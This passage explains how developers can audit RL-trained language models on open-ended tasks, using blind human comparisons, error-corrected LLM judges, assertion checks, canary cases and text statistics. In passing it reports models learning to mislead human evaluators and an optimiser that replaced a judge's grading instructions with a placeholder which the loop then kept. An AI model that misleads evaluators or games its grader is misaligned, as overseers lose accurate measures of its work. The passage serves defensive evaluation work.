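An essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent is a blind comparison. People who don't supply the training labels compare a response from the current policy with one from an earlier policy, without knowing which is which. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 785 comparisons, by the same formula, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. Disagreement between readers raises the number needed. If one policy's response is better 55% of the time but readers recognise the better response only 75% of the time, the measured win rate is 52.5%, and detecting it takes over 3,100 comparisons. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) cites an analysis of translation systems which found that detecting small differences requires an infeasible budget.

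Human readers can also share the evaluator's weaknesses. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues (2025) showing that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Subject experts and readers with time to check sources should be harder to mislead, but they also cost more.

A judge can reduce the number of human labels if developers correct for its errors. Solving the earlier equation for accuracy gives

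$$a = \frac{\text{pass rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

People label a sample to estimate the judge's true positive and false positive rates, and the judge grades everything else. Developers need a new sample after each round because training changes these rates. Correcting Zhou's final pass rate of 0.938 with the rates from before training (0.964 for true positives and 0.651 for false positives) would give an accuracy of 92%, when the true figure was 20%. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

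Another approach is to break quality into specific criteria before training starts. For a contract review task, Wahi's team wrote assertions that a good response should satisfy, and a judge checked each response against them. The judge is less likely to be influenced by style when checking an assertion such as "the response points out that the contract renews automatically" than when giving an overall grade. The judge can still be wrong, and a response can satisfy every assertion but read badly. Programs can check some requirements instead, such as word limits or whether a summary keeps the figures in its source.

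Developers can also plant cases that no honest response could pass, which Wahi calls canary cases. For example, they might remove a figure from a source document and add an assertion that the summary must state it. If a response passes, either the policy got the figure from somewhere it shouldn't have access to, or the judge is accepting invented content. The audit software needs similar tests. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire grading instructions with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it recorded the default rating of 3 out of 5 every time. The default happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings were, so the loop kept the placeholder as an improvement.

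Simple text statistics take almost no compute, so developers can run them after every round. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked length, the use of lists, copying from the source and the share of numbers, and compared these with the same statistics for responses that people had preferred. Longer answers or more lists aren't necessarily worse, so these statistics can't replace an audit of quality. Developers can use them to detect changes in the policy's responses that human preferences don't support, and to choose which responses to read first.
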